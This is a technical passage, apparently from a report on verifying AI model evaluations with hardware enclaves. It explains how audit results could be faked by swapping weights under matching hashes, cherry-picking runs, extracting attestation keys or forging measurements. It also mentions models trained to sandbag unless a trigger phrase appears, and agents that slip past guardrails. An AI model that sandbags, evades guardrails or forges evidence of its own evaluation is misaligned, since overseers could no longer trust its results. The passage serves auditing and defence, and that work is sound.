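The entry for weights assumes that the model runs inside the enclave. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an assistant program in an AWS Nitro enclave and verifies that it is the right program, but the program sends every prompt to Anthropic's Claude over the internet. The attestation is correct, but it covers only the assistant program, not Claude. A test program built this way could check the online service's certificate, but that would identify only the company, not the weights it used.

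An open network connection can affect the score as well as the secrecy of the questions. A model with a search tool may find the answers online, and a rigged test program could send the questions to a different model.

The simplest way to cover the settings is to put the system prompt, sampling settings, tool list and token budget in one file, S. The program hashes S and takes its settings from nowhere else. The user data then becomes

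u = H( n, H(M), H(C), H(Q), H(S), H(R) )

with M for the weights, C for the test code, Q for the questions, R for the results and n for the nonce, as before. S should state every value, including those left at their defaults, because few readers will look up the defaults of a particular software version.

### Inputs that change the run but not the hash

A launch measurement can be correct and still leave out something that changes the program's behaviour. The best-documented case is WhatsApp's Private Processing, a Meta service in which a language model summarises users' messages inside SEV-SNP virtual machines with H100 GPUs, so that Meta can't read them. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits before the service's release. The auditors assumed an attacker on Meta's staff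 who controlled the host machines, as an AI developer does when it hosts its own evaluation. Six consultants with full access to the source code spent 12 engineer-weeks on the audit and found 28 issues, eight of which they rated as high severity.

At start-up, each virtual machine copied files from a disk that the host supplied. One file set environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. On Linux, these variables can make a program load an extra library, so anyone who controlled the host could have run their own code inside the virtual machine with full privileges. Because no measurement included the disk, every client would still have received the correct hash. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, whose values must be short and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

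That repair is enough to keep hostile code out, but an evaluation needs a stricter rule. A value of 0.7 for temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, contains only permitted characters, as does a maximum answer length of 200. If the test program read either value from an unmeasured variable, the operator could change the score without running any code.

The launch measurement also didn't cover the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor uses to describe the machine's devices to the guest's operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs while it boots. Hess and colleagues supplied their own table and used it to write a chosen value to a chosen address in the guest's memory, without changing the launch measurement. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and the launch measurement now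 includes that hash.

A check also gives no protection if the program continues after the check fails. WhatsApp's virtual machines compared private files, such as weights and prompts, with entries in a transparency log. When the auditors altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service still started. Meta fixed this too.

Weights files can also carry code. Meta stored its models as Python pickle files, which can execute instructions when opened. Hess and colleagues rated this only as informational, but it would be far more serious in an evaluation, where the auditor may not look inside the weights. Hidden code could replace the scoring function and then request a valid signature on an invented score. The test program should therefore accept only a format that stores numbers but no instructions, such as safetensors. Meta switched to software that, according to Hess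 and colleagues, does not load models from pickle files.

Two of the high-severity findings were that a large company with experienced engineers had missed two of the four basic checks in its client. The client sent no nonce, so an old report would have worked indefinitely, and it accepted the firmware version stated in the report without comparing it with the chip's certificate.

Another security firm, NCC Group (2025), audited the same service. It describes a transparency log, kept by the network company Cloudflare, that holds hashes of the enclave images and of the language model's prompts. An evaluation could record a hash of a confidential system prompt in the same way. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, NCC Group also found that the virtual machines had unnecessary network interfaces, which a compromised host could have used to extract data.

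Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that an enclave must either measure a piece of data during boot or treat it as potentially hostile. An auditor can apply this rule by listing everything the host supplies, including disks, variables, device tables, network messages and the time of day. The developer must then build each item into the image, have measured software hash it before use, or make the program reject it.

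The auditor should also test the list by changing one byte of the weights, one word of the system prompt and one sampling setting, and checking whether the run stops or the signed hashes change. Trail of Bits believes this kind of negative testing, in which the tester deliberately supplies bad input, could have caught many of the WhatsApp issues.

By the launch, Meta had fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. One of those four affects every other check, because outsiders still could not rebuild the images from source. They could confirm that a hash was in the log, but not that the program with that hash did what Meta described.

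Even a complete measurement describes each item only as it was when the software hashed it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that an attacker who exploits a flaw in a machine-learning library could overwrite the weights afterwards or, in an enclave that holds several models, send requests to the wrong one. Their system, EVOLVE, adds a monitor to the virtual machine's firmware. The monitor checks function calls whose target is decided at run time and memory writes other than those to local variables. The enclave then signs the input, the output and a flag that shows whether anything interfered with the requested operation.

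EVOLVE made requests 7% slower on average for a decision tree and 113% slower for a small neural network. Neither figure is a good guide to the slowdown for a large language model. The monitor also checks code on the CPU, whereas a large model runs mostly on a GPU. For now, an auditor can reduce the risk by requiring an enclave that holds one model, runs one test and accepts no other connections.

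### How two models can share a hash

A large model usually comes as a folder of files, so somebody has to decide how to turn many files into one hash. Meta's method was to hash the contents of each file, put the results in alphabetical order of the file names, and hash that sequence. For two files this gives

D = H( H(file 1), H(file 2) )

The file names determine the order but are not included in the hash. Suppose X and Y are the weights of two different models, and the test program always loads the file called "model".

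| | Folder A | Folder B |
|---|---|---|
| First file | "draft", containing X | "model", containing X |
| Second file | "model", containing Y | "spare", containing Y |
| Hash of the folder | H( H(X), H(Y) ) | H( H(X), H(Y) ) |
| Model that the program loads | Y | X |

A developer could have the enclave test folder A and then deploy folder B, and the hashes would match without anyone breaking the hash function. Hess and colleagues show the same trick with WhatsApp's prompts, where renaming two files replaces the prompt for long conversations with the one for short conversations.

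The method works only if both models are already in the folder when the program hashes it. A reviewer who could open the folder might ask what the extra file was for. The auditor of a secret model can't open the folder, but can require the signed results to list the name and size of every file.

The audit's executive summary lists this issue as resolved, but the finding and the detailed fix review list it as unresolved. The detailed review is more credible because it includes Meta's reasons for leaving the method in place. Meta replied that its private files cannot run code in the virtual machine and that internal controls make the attack harder. That may be a fair answer for a service that protects messages, but it does not help an evaluation, where the hash should expose anyone who fraudulently swaps one model for another.

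Hess and colleagues recommend packing the folder into a single archive that preserves names and structure, then hashing the archive. Hashing a list with the name, length and hash of each file would work too. They also recommend labeling each file with its purpose and having the program check the label before loading the file, so that nobody can register a file for one use and load it for another.

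Comparing only part of a hash can have the same effect as using a weak hash. Hess and colleagues describe a hypothetical engineer who changes a bootloader to compare only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough that a computer can generate files until one matches. The altered bootloader would change the launch measurement, but outsiders would have no reason to suspect the new value if the change went in with a legitimate update and they couldn't rebuild the image.

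### What a true report leaves open

If the program records every condition and hashes everything properly, the report is good evidence of what happened in the run, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) states this limit for a similar system.

Jin and colleagues' system, proof-of-guardrail, lets the developer of an AI agent prove that a guardrail, a program that screens requests and answers, ran before each response. The guardrail's code is public, and the enclave measures it at launch, before the developer's private agent loads. The enclave later signs a hash of the request and the response. In simulated attacks, verification detected every change to the guardrail's code, the signed report or the response. But they warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as "proof-of-safety".

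Guardrails can make mistakes even when the proof is valid. In the experiments, the content filter, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples, so the other 46% would get through with a valid proof attached. Because the code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also study it and build an agent that evades the guardrail. The program in the experiments called all its language models, including Llama Guard, through online services. The signature covered the code that called the filter, but users had to trust the online service to run the right model.

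The filter's errors also affect scoring, because many safety evaluations use a model to judge the answers. Of the examples that Llama Guard flagged, 59% were unsafe. At these rates, a test with 100 unsafe answers would produce about 92 flags, 38 of them on harmless answers. The total would be nearly right by coincidence, and could be far off on a model that made different mistakes. The signature would show which judge ran and what it decided, but the auditor would need a sample of human-labeled answers to measure the judge's accuracy.

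Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, and they suggest restricting the agent to text prompts that cannot execute. That restriction won't work for evaluations of coding or hacking agents, which need to run commands to be tested. The auditor should require the agent to run in a separate virtual machine from the program that does the scoring and signing.

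Experts in the subject have to judge whether the test measures the danger at all. A model might answer multiple-choice biology questions well and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory, or the reverse.

The report also can't show that the model did its best. Schnabl and colleagues list intentional underperformance as a problem for audits, citing a 2025 paper by van der Weij and colleagues. The hash identifies the weights, but a developer could have trained the model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, and the secrecy of the weights makes this harder to discover. An auditor can repeat the test with other system prompts, more attempts and a larger token budget, and look for oddities such as a model failing easy questions while solving hard ones. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

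Contamination, where a model has seen the questions during training, inflates scores. Trask and colleagues cite two studies of this problem. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that the inflation grows with the amount of leaked data and the size of the model. An enclave keeps the questions from leaking during the test, but it can't show whether they leaked earlier.

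If the developer publishes the hash of the weights in a transparency log before the auditor writes the questions, those weights cannot have been trained on those questions. The model may still have trained on very similar questions, so the auditor should avoid rewording old ones.

### From the tested model to the deployed one

A signed result covers one set of weights under one set of conditions, but the developer can change the public service at any time. An inference enclave like the one Schnabl and colleagues designed can prove to a customer that the service loaded the audited weights. Without such a proof, customers must rely on the developer's promise that the product matches what was tested.

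Even if the weights match, the deployed service may use a different system prompt, give the model tools that the test left out, or place filters in front of it. A company may also offer several models under one name and send each request to whichever is cheapest. The developer should publish the settings file S for both the test and the deployed service, or at least have an enclave record the hashes of both files, so that readers can tell whether the settings differ.

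Many companies deploy a quantized model. An enclave's signature can prove that the quantized model was derived from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The enclave would issue the same kind of signature for a program that rounded every weight to zero, even though the resulting model would produce nonsense.

Schnabl and colleagues found a gap of 7.5 points in multiple-choice accuracy between the 4-bit and 16-bit models they tested. The gap has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 4-bit model's summaries were also less similar to the reference text, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.58 for the 16-bit model.

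Rare failures are much harder to compare. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 500 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A service that receives a million such requests a day could then produce 6,000 dangerous answers. Two models could both pass that test and still differ greatly in how often they fail. The auditor should run both on the same questions, including the ones most likely to cause failures, and report each model's total failures and how often their answers disagree.

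### Choosing the best of several true results

A developer can mislead the reader without forging anything by running the test several times and publishing the best result. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can get a different score each time.

Suppose that a safety test has 500 questions, and that on each run the model has an independent 50% chance of passing each one. Its true pass rate is 50%, and the standard error of a single score is

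√( 0.5 × 0.5 / 500 ) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The highest of ten independent scores lies on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate:

1.54 × 2.24 ≈ 3.4 points

The developer can therefore expect to publish a score of about 53.4%. All ten reports signed by the hardware are accurate, including the nine that the developer doesn't publish. The gain rises slowly with the number of runs.

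| Runs started | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.3% |
| 5 | 52.6% |
| 10 | 53.4% |
| 100 | 55.6% |

If a regulator sets a pass mark, a few points can decide whether a model passes. With a pass mark of 53%, this model would have about a 10% chance of passing on one run and about a 64% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer would publish the lowest score, so repeated runs would similarly raise the chance of getting a score below the limit.

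The effect is smaller when the model answers consistently. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of half the questions and a 10% chance of passing each of the rest, the true rate is still 50%, and the best of ten runs is only about 2.1 points higher. Schnabl and colleagues report three accuracy scores for their 4-bit model, the best of which is 1.7 points above the average of the three. They attribute the differences to random sampling.

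The developer may be able to stop a bad run before it produces a report. Refusals tend to be short, so a run in which the model refuses most dangerous requests ends sooner. An operator who sees a run taking unusually long could therefore switch it off.

The remedy is to register the plan before the test and log every run that starts. Bicakci proposes something similar for grant scoring, in which the agency signs a description of the model, rubric and prompt when it adopts them and places it in a transparency log, so that nobody can later change the definition of a correct run. He advises against letting the agency keep this record itself, and an AI developer has the same conflict of interest if it keeps the record for its own evaluations.

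1. The developer and the auditor publish a plan with the hashes of the weights, test code, questions and settings. It states the number of runs and how to combine their scores, for example by taking the average.
2. After the plan is in the log, the auditor sends a nonce. The program uses it, together with the run number, to compute the seed, the value that determines the model's random choices.
3. The program writes a start entry to the log. It does not decrypt the questions until it has a signed receipt from the log.
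4. The program logs the result of each completed run. If a start entry has no result, the published score has to mention the abandoned run and treat it as the plan prescribes.

A developer who could choose the seed might try hundreds in private and register the one with the most favorable result. Without the receipt, the host, which carries all the enclave's network traffic, could block the start entry while letting the run continue. Because runs can crash, the plan should allow replacements but limit their number.

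The log needs checking too. WhatsApp's client originally did not check which log an entry came from, so it would have accepted one from an unmonitored test log. Meta has fixed this. Hess and colleagues also observe that the system depends on a single outside party to keep the log honestly. Meta has not yet changed that. The plan should name the log, and the auditor should keep copies of its entries.

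This procedure covers only the runs inside enclaves. If the questions are secret, the auditor can count those runs independently, because each new enclave needs its own encrypted copy of the questions. If the questions are public, the developer can rehearse on ordinary servers as often as it likes. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who documented that a leading AI company tested 27 private variants of a model on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena and published the one that scored highest. Registration would not have prevented those rehearsals. A fresh run with an unpredictable seed would remove the part of the winning variant's lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from tuning the model to the test.

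## Judging whether the signing key could have been extracted

An attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signed it has stayed secret. Researchers have extracted signing keys from Intel servers by observing memory traffic, and from one generation of AMD processors using software alone. The auditor has to find out whether anyone who would gain from a false result could have extracted a key from the machine that ran the evaluation, or from any other machine whose signature the verifier would accept.

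### What a thief can do with the key

If a developer has copied the attestation key k from one of its own servers, an ordinary computer with no enclave can answer the auditor's nonce. The computer generates a key pair, fills in a report with the values the auditor expects and a hash of the new public key, and signs the report with k, so all four of the auditor's checks pass.

The auditor then encrypts the questions to a computer on which the developer can read everything. The developer can run a more cautious model, delete the dangerous answers or make up the score, and then sign a second report that ties the result to the hashes of the agreed weights, test code and settings. Both reports can go into a transparency log, which will preserve them unaltered even though they are false.

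A verifier cannot detect the forgery from the signature, because a signature depends only on the key and the message, not on the machine that computed it. The signature would still verify if the forger filled the measurement field with zeros, a value that no known program hashes to. Comparing the measurement with the expected value would expose the zeros, but a careful forger would copy the expected value from the published source.

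Stolen signing keys are a risk to the developer too. A technician at the hosting company who has one can imitate an enclave and get the developer to encrypt its weights to a key the technician holds.

The theft can happen long before the evaluation. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a key from a processor months or years before it is installed, for instance if the processor is second-hand, and use it later. A result recorded in a transparency log before the theft is still good evidence. But an attacker who only observes memory traffic changes nothing in the machine, so the auditor will rarely know when the theft happened.

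### How repeated ciphertext gives away a secret number

Intel and AMD both sign their reports with elliptic-curve signatures. For each signature, the signer picks a secret number e, uses it once, and computes a public value r from it. The signer then calculates

s = ( z + r·k ) / e  (mod q)

where z is a hash of the report, k is the private key and q is a fixed public number. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns e can rearrange the equation:

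k = ( s·e − z ) / r  (mod q)

Everything on the right except e is public, so a single leaked e reveals the private key.

The leak happens while the program computes r, which requires multiplying a fixed point on the curve by e. To save time, the program prepares a small table of multiples of that point. It then works through e a few bits at a time, fetching the table entry those bits select. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number needs 64 fetches.

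With deterministic encryption, an observer on the memory wires can link each table entry to a ciphertext without having the encryption key, because the contents of the table are predictable. When one of those ciphertexts passes again, the observer knows which entry the program fetched and therefore which bits of e selected it. In this example, the ciphertexts are made up:

| Fetch | Ciphertext on the wires | Matching table entry | Bits of e |
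|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d20f… | 9 | 1001 |
| 2 | 71ac… | 3 | 0011 |
| 3 | d20f… | 9 | 1001 |

After 64 fetches the observer has the whole of e. An observer who misses a few can still recover it. Five missing fetches leave 16⁵ possibilities, about a million, and the observer can find the right one by checking them against the public key.

Cryptographic programmers have long written "constant-time" code, in which neither the timing nor the sequence of memory addresses depends on the secret. This protects against an attacker who measures time or watches addresses, but it doesn't help here because the observer recognises the values themselves.

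### The extraction of Intel's keys

*SGAxe* describes a software attack on Intel's attestation that needed no circuit on the memory wires. The attack recovered the key that the quoting enclave uses to encrypt its stored data.

The attack in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used a memory interposer, but it recorded only which addresses an SGX program accessed, because the original SGX's encryption hid the values. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites that paper for an estimated equipment cost of about $170,000.

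In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. They used an interposer to monitor memory traffic and extract an SGX attestation key. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the interposer cost under $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics. The extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. This press figure may not include preparation, but an operator who keeps a server for years has plenty of time to prepare.

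Some of the same researchers announced TEE.fail in October 2025 and published it at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It extended the attack to DDR5 and TDX, again for under $1,000. The lower price matters more for a technician or a small hosting company than for an AI developer, which could easily have spent $170,000.

The equipment could observe only one of the server's 16 memory channels, so Chuang and colleagues also modified the host's operating system to send the data they wanted over that channel. An attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its software, and a developer that runs its own servers has both.

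Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's provisioning certification key (PCK) from one signing operation. The PCK sits one level above the attestation key that WireTap extracted, so they could use it to certify attestation keys of their own and sign any SGX or TDX report with them. Revoking a single attestation key would not stop an attacker who has the PCK, because the attacker can make another at once. Intel would have to revoke the PCK's certificate, which it can do only if it learns of the theft.

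The machine had the status UpToDate, the best that Intel's verification data can give. This status shows that the machine has Intel's current fixes, but there is no fix for this attack, so an auditor would be wrong to take it as proof that the machine is safe from known attacks. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors by updating their microcode, the processor's internal instructions.

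Chuang and colleagues then tried their forged credentials on working systems. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses TDX so that its users don't have to trust the operators of its machines. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without being detected. They also passed attestation for a language-model service that ran with no enclave protection, presenting a GPU report from another computer.

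An attacker may not need the attestation key to decrypt an evaluation's confidential data. Secret, a network that runs confidential contracts in SGX enclaves, protects all the contracts with one master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained that master key by extracting a private key that belonged to Secret's own enclave program, without extracting any of Intel's keys. The equivalent in an evaluation is the enclave's own private key. Anyone who extracts it from memory can decrypt the questions and the weights, even though every attestation report in the evaluation is genuine.

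### What the same method took from AMD machines

Chuang and colleagues also attacked SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Ciphertext hiding on these processors keeps the hypervisor from reading a guest's ciphertext, but it does not stop an interposer. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while its constant-time signing code ran inside a confidential virtual machine.

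Those keys belonged to the software in the virtual machine. AMD's own attestation key, the VCEK, stayed secret, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who watches an AMD server's memory can forge its attestation reports. The VCEK stayed secret probably because AMD's Secure Processor has its own memory inside the chip, which an interposer can't reach. Intel's signing enclaves, by contrast, run on the main processor cores and keep their data in ordinary server memory.

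The result still affects an evaluation on AMD hardware. In the faster design by Duddu and colleagues, the enclave signs each answer with its own key. An operator who extracts that key can sign altered answers, and the hardware report that certifies the key will still be genuine. The auditor should therefore require a final hardware report that covers a hash of all the answers, and should not rely on the individual signatures as proof.

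### A root secret taken from Milan chips by software

The attestation key is also no longer protected on one generation of AMD processors, EPYC Milan (sold as EPYC 7003), which is AMD's third server generation and the first with SEV-SNP. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which that key, the VCEK, is derived, without having to open the server.

AMD designed the VCEK to survive the theft of an old key. The chip's fuses hold a root seed, and the chip computes a chain of values from it. In simplified form:

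s(255) = root seed,  s(i−1) = H( s(i) )

The key for firmware version v comes from a secret s(v), and applying the one-way hash function H to s(v) gives s(v-1). Someone who steals s(4) can compute s(3) and s(2) but not s(5), because that would require reversing the hash. A verifier that requires version 5 will therefore reject attestations forged with a secret stolen from version 4.

Someone with the root seed starts at the top of the chain and can compute the key for every version, including versions that AMD has not released yet.

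Shen and Qin obtained the seed in two stages. In the first, which they call MilanLaunchy, they exploited a flaw in how Milan chips decrypt their firmware to run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 and had already raised the version number in response, so exploiting it alone gave access only to old keys. In the second stage, BadFuse, they discovered that the chip stopped firmware from reading the seed but not from writing to the fuses that hold it. They found two ways to use those writes to learn the seed.

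The attacker needs administrator control of the host and the ability to replace the boot firmware in the motherboard's flash memory, which the server's remote-management controller normally allows. The server's owner has both, but a customer who rents one virtual machine has neither. In a separate, older attack, which Shen and Qin attribute to Buhren and colleagues, someone who opens the case can extract seeds from three generations of AMD chips, up to and including Milan, by disturbing the voltage at the right moment.

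AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) states that MilanLaunchy is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. That reassures an owner who wants to keep intruders out, but not an auditor who suspects the owner, because Milan chips will still start the old, flawed firmware if somebody installs it. After extracting the seed, the owner can reinstall the newest version or do without the chip.

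The bulletin doesn't mention BadFuse. Shen and Qin reported the attack to AMD and quote the company's reply that an internal expert thought no action was necessary because BadFuse depends on the earlier attack. It does, but whoever controls the firmware on a Milan chip can always use the earlier attack.

A firmware update can't restore trust in these chips, because the new key it gives the chip comes from the same seed. Raising the minimum version in the verifier doesn't help either, since a forger can claim any version. The code that starts the Secure Processor is permanent, and the remedies that Shen and Qin propose, such as write protection for the fuses, require changes to the hardware or to that permanent code. Switching to the VLEK, the alternative key that cloud companies can use, doesn't solve the problem because, according to Shen and Qin, AMD delivers the VLEK to the chip through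 a channel that the VCEK secures.

An ordinary firmware flaw is much easier to recover from. In 2025, AMD disclosed one that let a local administrator load malicious microcode, and it released updates to fix the flaw. The affected chips included Milan and the following generation, according to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*. A confidential virtual machine can check its attestation report to confirm that the machine has the updates. That report is useful evidence on the later chips, where nobody has shown how to extract the seed, but on Milan a forger can produce a report that falsely shows the updates are installed.

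Shen and Qin carried out their attack on only one chip model, the EPYC 7413, but they trace the flaw to code and keys that all Milan chips share. They published a complete exploit, so others can check the result. In its current form, the attack doesn't work on AMD's later server chips, because those compare the decrypted firmware with a signed hash, which blocks the first stage.

That gives some reassurance about later chips, though less than it did before August 2026. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reports another way to run code on the Secure Processor, credited to Shen, which affects every generation from Milan to the current Turin. The attack requires physical access, and AMD released fixes for its main server lines between November and December 2025. The bulletin doesn't report that anyone extracted a key. But running code on the Secure Processor was also the first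 stage of the attack on Milan, and AMD has not said publicly whether later chips protect their fuses against writing. An auditor should therefore insist on the fixed firmware.

The auditor can't always confirm that fix from the version number. AMD notes that on Milan the bootloader's version stayed the same. The report shows the fix in a separate flag, bit 5 of the platform information, which the verifier has to check explicitly.

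### Why "out of scope" is no answer in an audit

Intel and AMD both reply that their products don't promise protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research doesn't change its position, and acknowledges that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* had already declined to fix a different physical attack on memory because such attacks were outside what its products promise.

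The position is consistent, and Intel has stated it publicly since 2021. It also suits the customer the manufacturers had in mind, a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider. Such a company worries about break-ins through the network and about other tenants, but has little reason to think the provider would solder circuits to its own servers to read one client's data.

Enclaves did not always depend on the operator for physical security. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* describes a standard model for SGX in which only the processor package and the protected program are trusted, and the attacker may tap the memory wires. The original SGX's encryption was designed for that model, and some people who rely on enclaves today still assume it. Chuang and colleagues observe that server enclaves depend on the operator for physical security, while many applications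 use them precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

An evaluation on the developer's own server is such an application. The auditor uses attestation because the developer might want to change the score, but the manufacturers promise protection only if whoever holds the server doesn't attack it physically. They call physical attacks "out of scope", which means they make no claim about the attack the auditor cares about most. The auditor would therefore have to trust the developer, the party being checked, not to attack the server.

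Intel does not plan to list WireTap in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so an auditor's scan of the server against that catalogue won't flag this attack. Intel also recommends a mode that adds check values to memory. This helps against attacks that redirect memory accesses, but it doesn't stop an attacker from listening to memory traffic, so a developer who cites this mode hasn't shown that the server is protected against TEE.fail.

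Intel also suggests that owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. This works if the owner is a cloud company that both sides trust, but if the owner is the developer under audit, it proves that the party with a motive to extract the key controlled the machine.

How exposed an evaluation is depends on who controls the server:

| Arrangement | Who could take an Intel key by watching memory | Who could take the seed of a Milan chip |
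|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the server | The developer | The developer |
| The developer rents a virtual machine | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| The developer rents a whole machine | The cloud company | The cloud company, and the developer if it can replace the boot firmware |
| The cloud company made the model | The developer, as cloud company | The developer, as cloud company |

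The second and third rows are reassuring only if the verifier accepts reports from the rented machine and no other. Otherwise, the developer could extract a key from a server in its own office and use it to forge the report.

A developer could object that these attacks assume it would commit a fraud that would ruin it if discovered. The objection has some force, especially for TEE.fail, which needs one person to install equipment in a server and another to alter its software. The Milan attack needs only an administrator and a few restarts that look like maintenance, which means far fewer people have to keep quiet. In either case, the auditor would be relying on the developer's reputation, which it could have done without an enclave.

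### Keys that the manufacturer controls

With the manufacturer's cooperation, someone could produce a false report without stealing a key. A verifier accepts any key with a certificate leading back to Intel's, AMD's or Nvidia's root, and the manufacturer decides which keys get one. It could certify a key that was never inside a chip, and reports signed with that key would pass every check. Users of an enclave therefore still have to trust the processor's manufacturer. In theory, according to heise online, they don't have to trust anyone else, whereas on an ordinary server they would have to trust many more parties.

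Intel could sign as a single-processor machine without issuing a new certificate, because it stores a copy of the machine's root key and can compute the PCK from it. AMD issues a certificate for each chip at each firmware version, so it must be able to compute the public half of keys the chip has not yet used, presumably from a stored copy of the seed or of something derived from it.

There is no public evidence that a manufacturer has ever done this, and one that did would risk its server business for a single customer's score. It is easier to imagine an employee misusing access to the signing system, an intruder stealing a root key, or a government ordering the company to issue a certificate. That risk is usually acceptable in an audit for a domestic regulator, but less so when the result is meant to convince a foreign government that distrusts the manufacturer's government.

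Some precautions reduce the risk. The auditor can record the chip's certificate and public key before the evaluation and refuse any others. The auditor would then detect a newly certified key, but not a copy of the recorded key. Also requiring a GPU report from Nvidia adds limited protection, because a forger with a false CPU report can attach a genuine report from any suitable GPU. Repeating the evaluation on Intel and AMD machines, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, gives more protection, because a forger would then need keys for both kinds of machine.

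### What to ask about the machine

The processor's generation settles most of the question, so the auditor should ask for the exact model and compare it with the certificate.

| Processor | Published extraction | Firmware to require |
|---|---|---|
| Third-generation Xeon, DDR4 | SGX attestation key (WireTap) | None prevents it |
| Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, DDR5 | PCK (TEE.fail, shown on the fifth generation) | None prevents it |
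| EPYC 7003 (Milan) | Root seed, by software alone | None restores trust |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Genoa) | No attestation key in the work above | GenoaPI 1.0.0.H or later |
| EPYC 9005 (Turin) | Keys of software in the virtual machine (TEE.fail) | Turin PI 1.0.0.8 or later |

For an evaluation on the developer's own premises, the options in the last two rows are the better choice for protecting the signing key, but they don't protect against an interposer that reads the enclave's other secrets. The verifier should reject all Milan certificates except those of named machines that nobody with an interest in the result has ever administered.

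The auditor should ask which firmware versions the machine has run since it was manufactured, because the attestation report covers only the current version. A Milan server whose firmware is perfect today may have run a version from 2021 for an afternoon. Maintenance records written by the developer can help, but the auditor would be relying on the developer's own account.

The auditor should ask who has had administrator rights on the host, who has been able to open its case, and when. They should also ask who can replace the boot firmware and whether the processor had a previous owner. The auditor should ask this about every machine that the verifier would accept, which is practical only if there are few such machines.

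If the answers show that the wrong people had access to the machine at some point, it may be possible to replace its keys. The owner of an Intel server with several processors could in principle have it generate and register new root keys while the auditor watches. Intel would also have to revoke the old certificate, or any stolen key would keep working. A Milan chip can't replace its keys because its seed is in the fuses, so the auditor should ask for a different machine.

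## Judging whether the measurement could have been forged with the key intact

A developer who can make the chip sign a false measurement doesn't need to steal its key. The report comes from the right machine, contains the auditor's nonce and verifies under the genuine key, but it identifies a program that never ran. Accepting reports from only one named chip limits the harm from a stolen key, but it doesn't help here because the named chip signs the false report.

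Researchers have forged measurements on AMD servers since 2024 and on Intel TDX since September 2026. Some of the attacks need a circuit on the memory wires, and others need only an administrator's control of the server. The auditor therefore has to ask about firmware as well as who could enter the server room.

### Where the measurement is kept until the chip signs it

The hardware computes the launch measurement once, when the virtual machine starts, and copies it into every report the machine later requests. An evaluation may request its last report hours after the start. Until then, the measurement is stored as a 48-byte value in the server's ordinary memory, and a forger only has to replace that value.

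*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) explains how AMD's chips store the measurement. The Secure Processor keeps a page of data about each virtual machine, including the measurement and the debugging flag. It encrypts these pages under a new key each time the server restarts, but it adds no check value, so it can't detect whether somebody has overwritten a page. Only the reverse map table (RMP), in which AMD's processors record who owns each page of memory, keeps the hypervisor from writing to these pages, and the RMP is itself in ordinary memory.

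A forger who gets past the RMP but lacks the encryption key can still copy an existing measurement, though they can't write one of their choice. The host starts the approved image and saves its encrypted measurement. It then starts an altered image and overwrites that image's measurement with the saved copy. The Secure Processor decrypts the copy and signs the value the auditor expects. This worked every time Schlüter and colleagues tried it.

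On Intel's machines, the TDX module keeps the measurement in a control structure in memory, encrypted under the virtual machine's own key.

A false launch measurement also makes all later records unreliable, because the auditor trusts the hashes of the weights, questions and settings only if approved software computed them. For that one run, the forger can do everything a stolen key would allow, including reading the questions.

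### Two addresses for the same memory

Every memory module has a small chip that records its capacity. BadRAM, an attack that researchers disclosed in late 2024, changed this record so that the module appeared larger than it was. The processor then used addresses with no memory behind them, and the module responded with memory that already had another address. Suppose a module of 16 gigabytes claims to hold 32:

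| Address the host uses | Actual place in the module | Entry in the RMP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GB | 5 GB | Protected; the host may not write |
| 21 GB | 5 GB | Free; the host may write |

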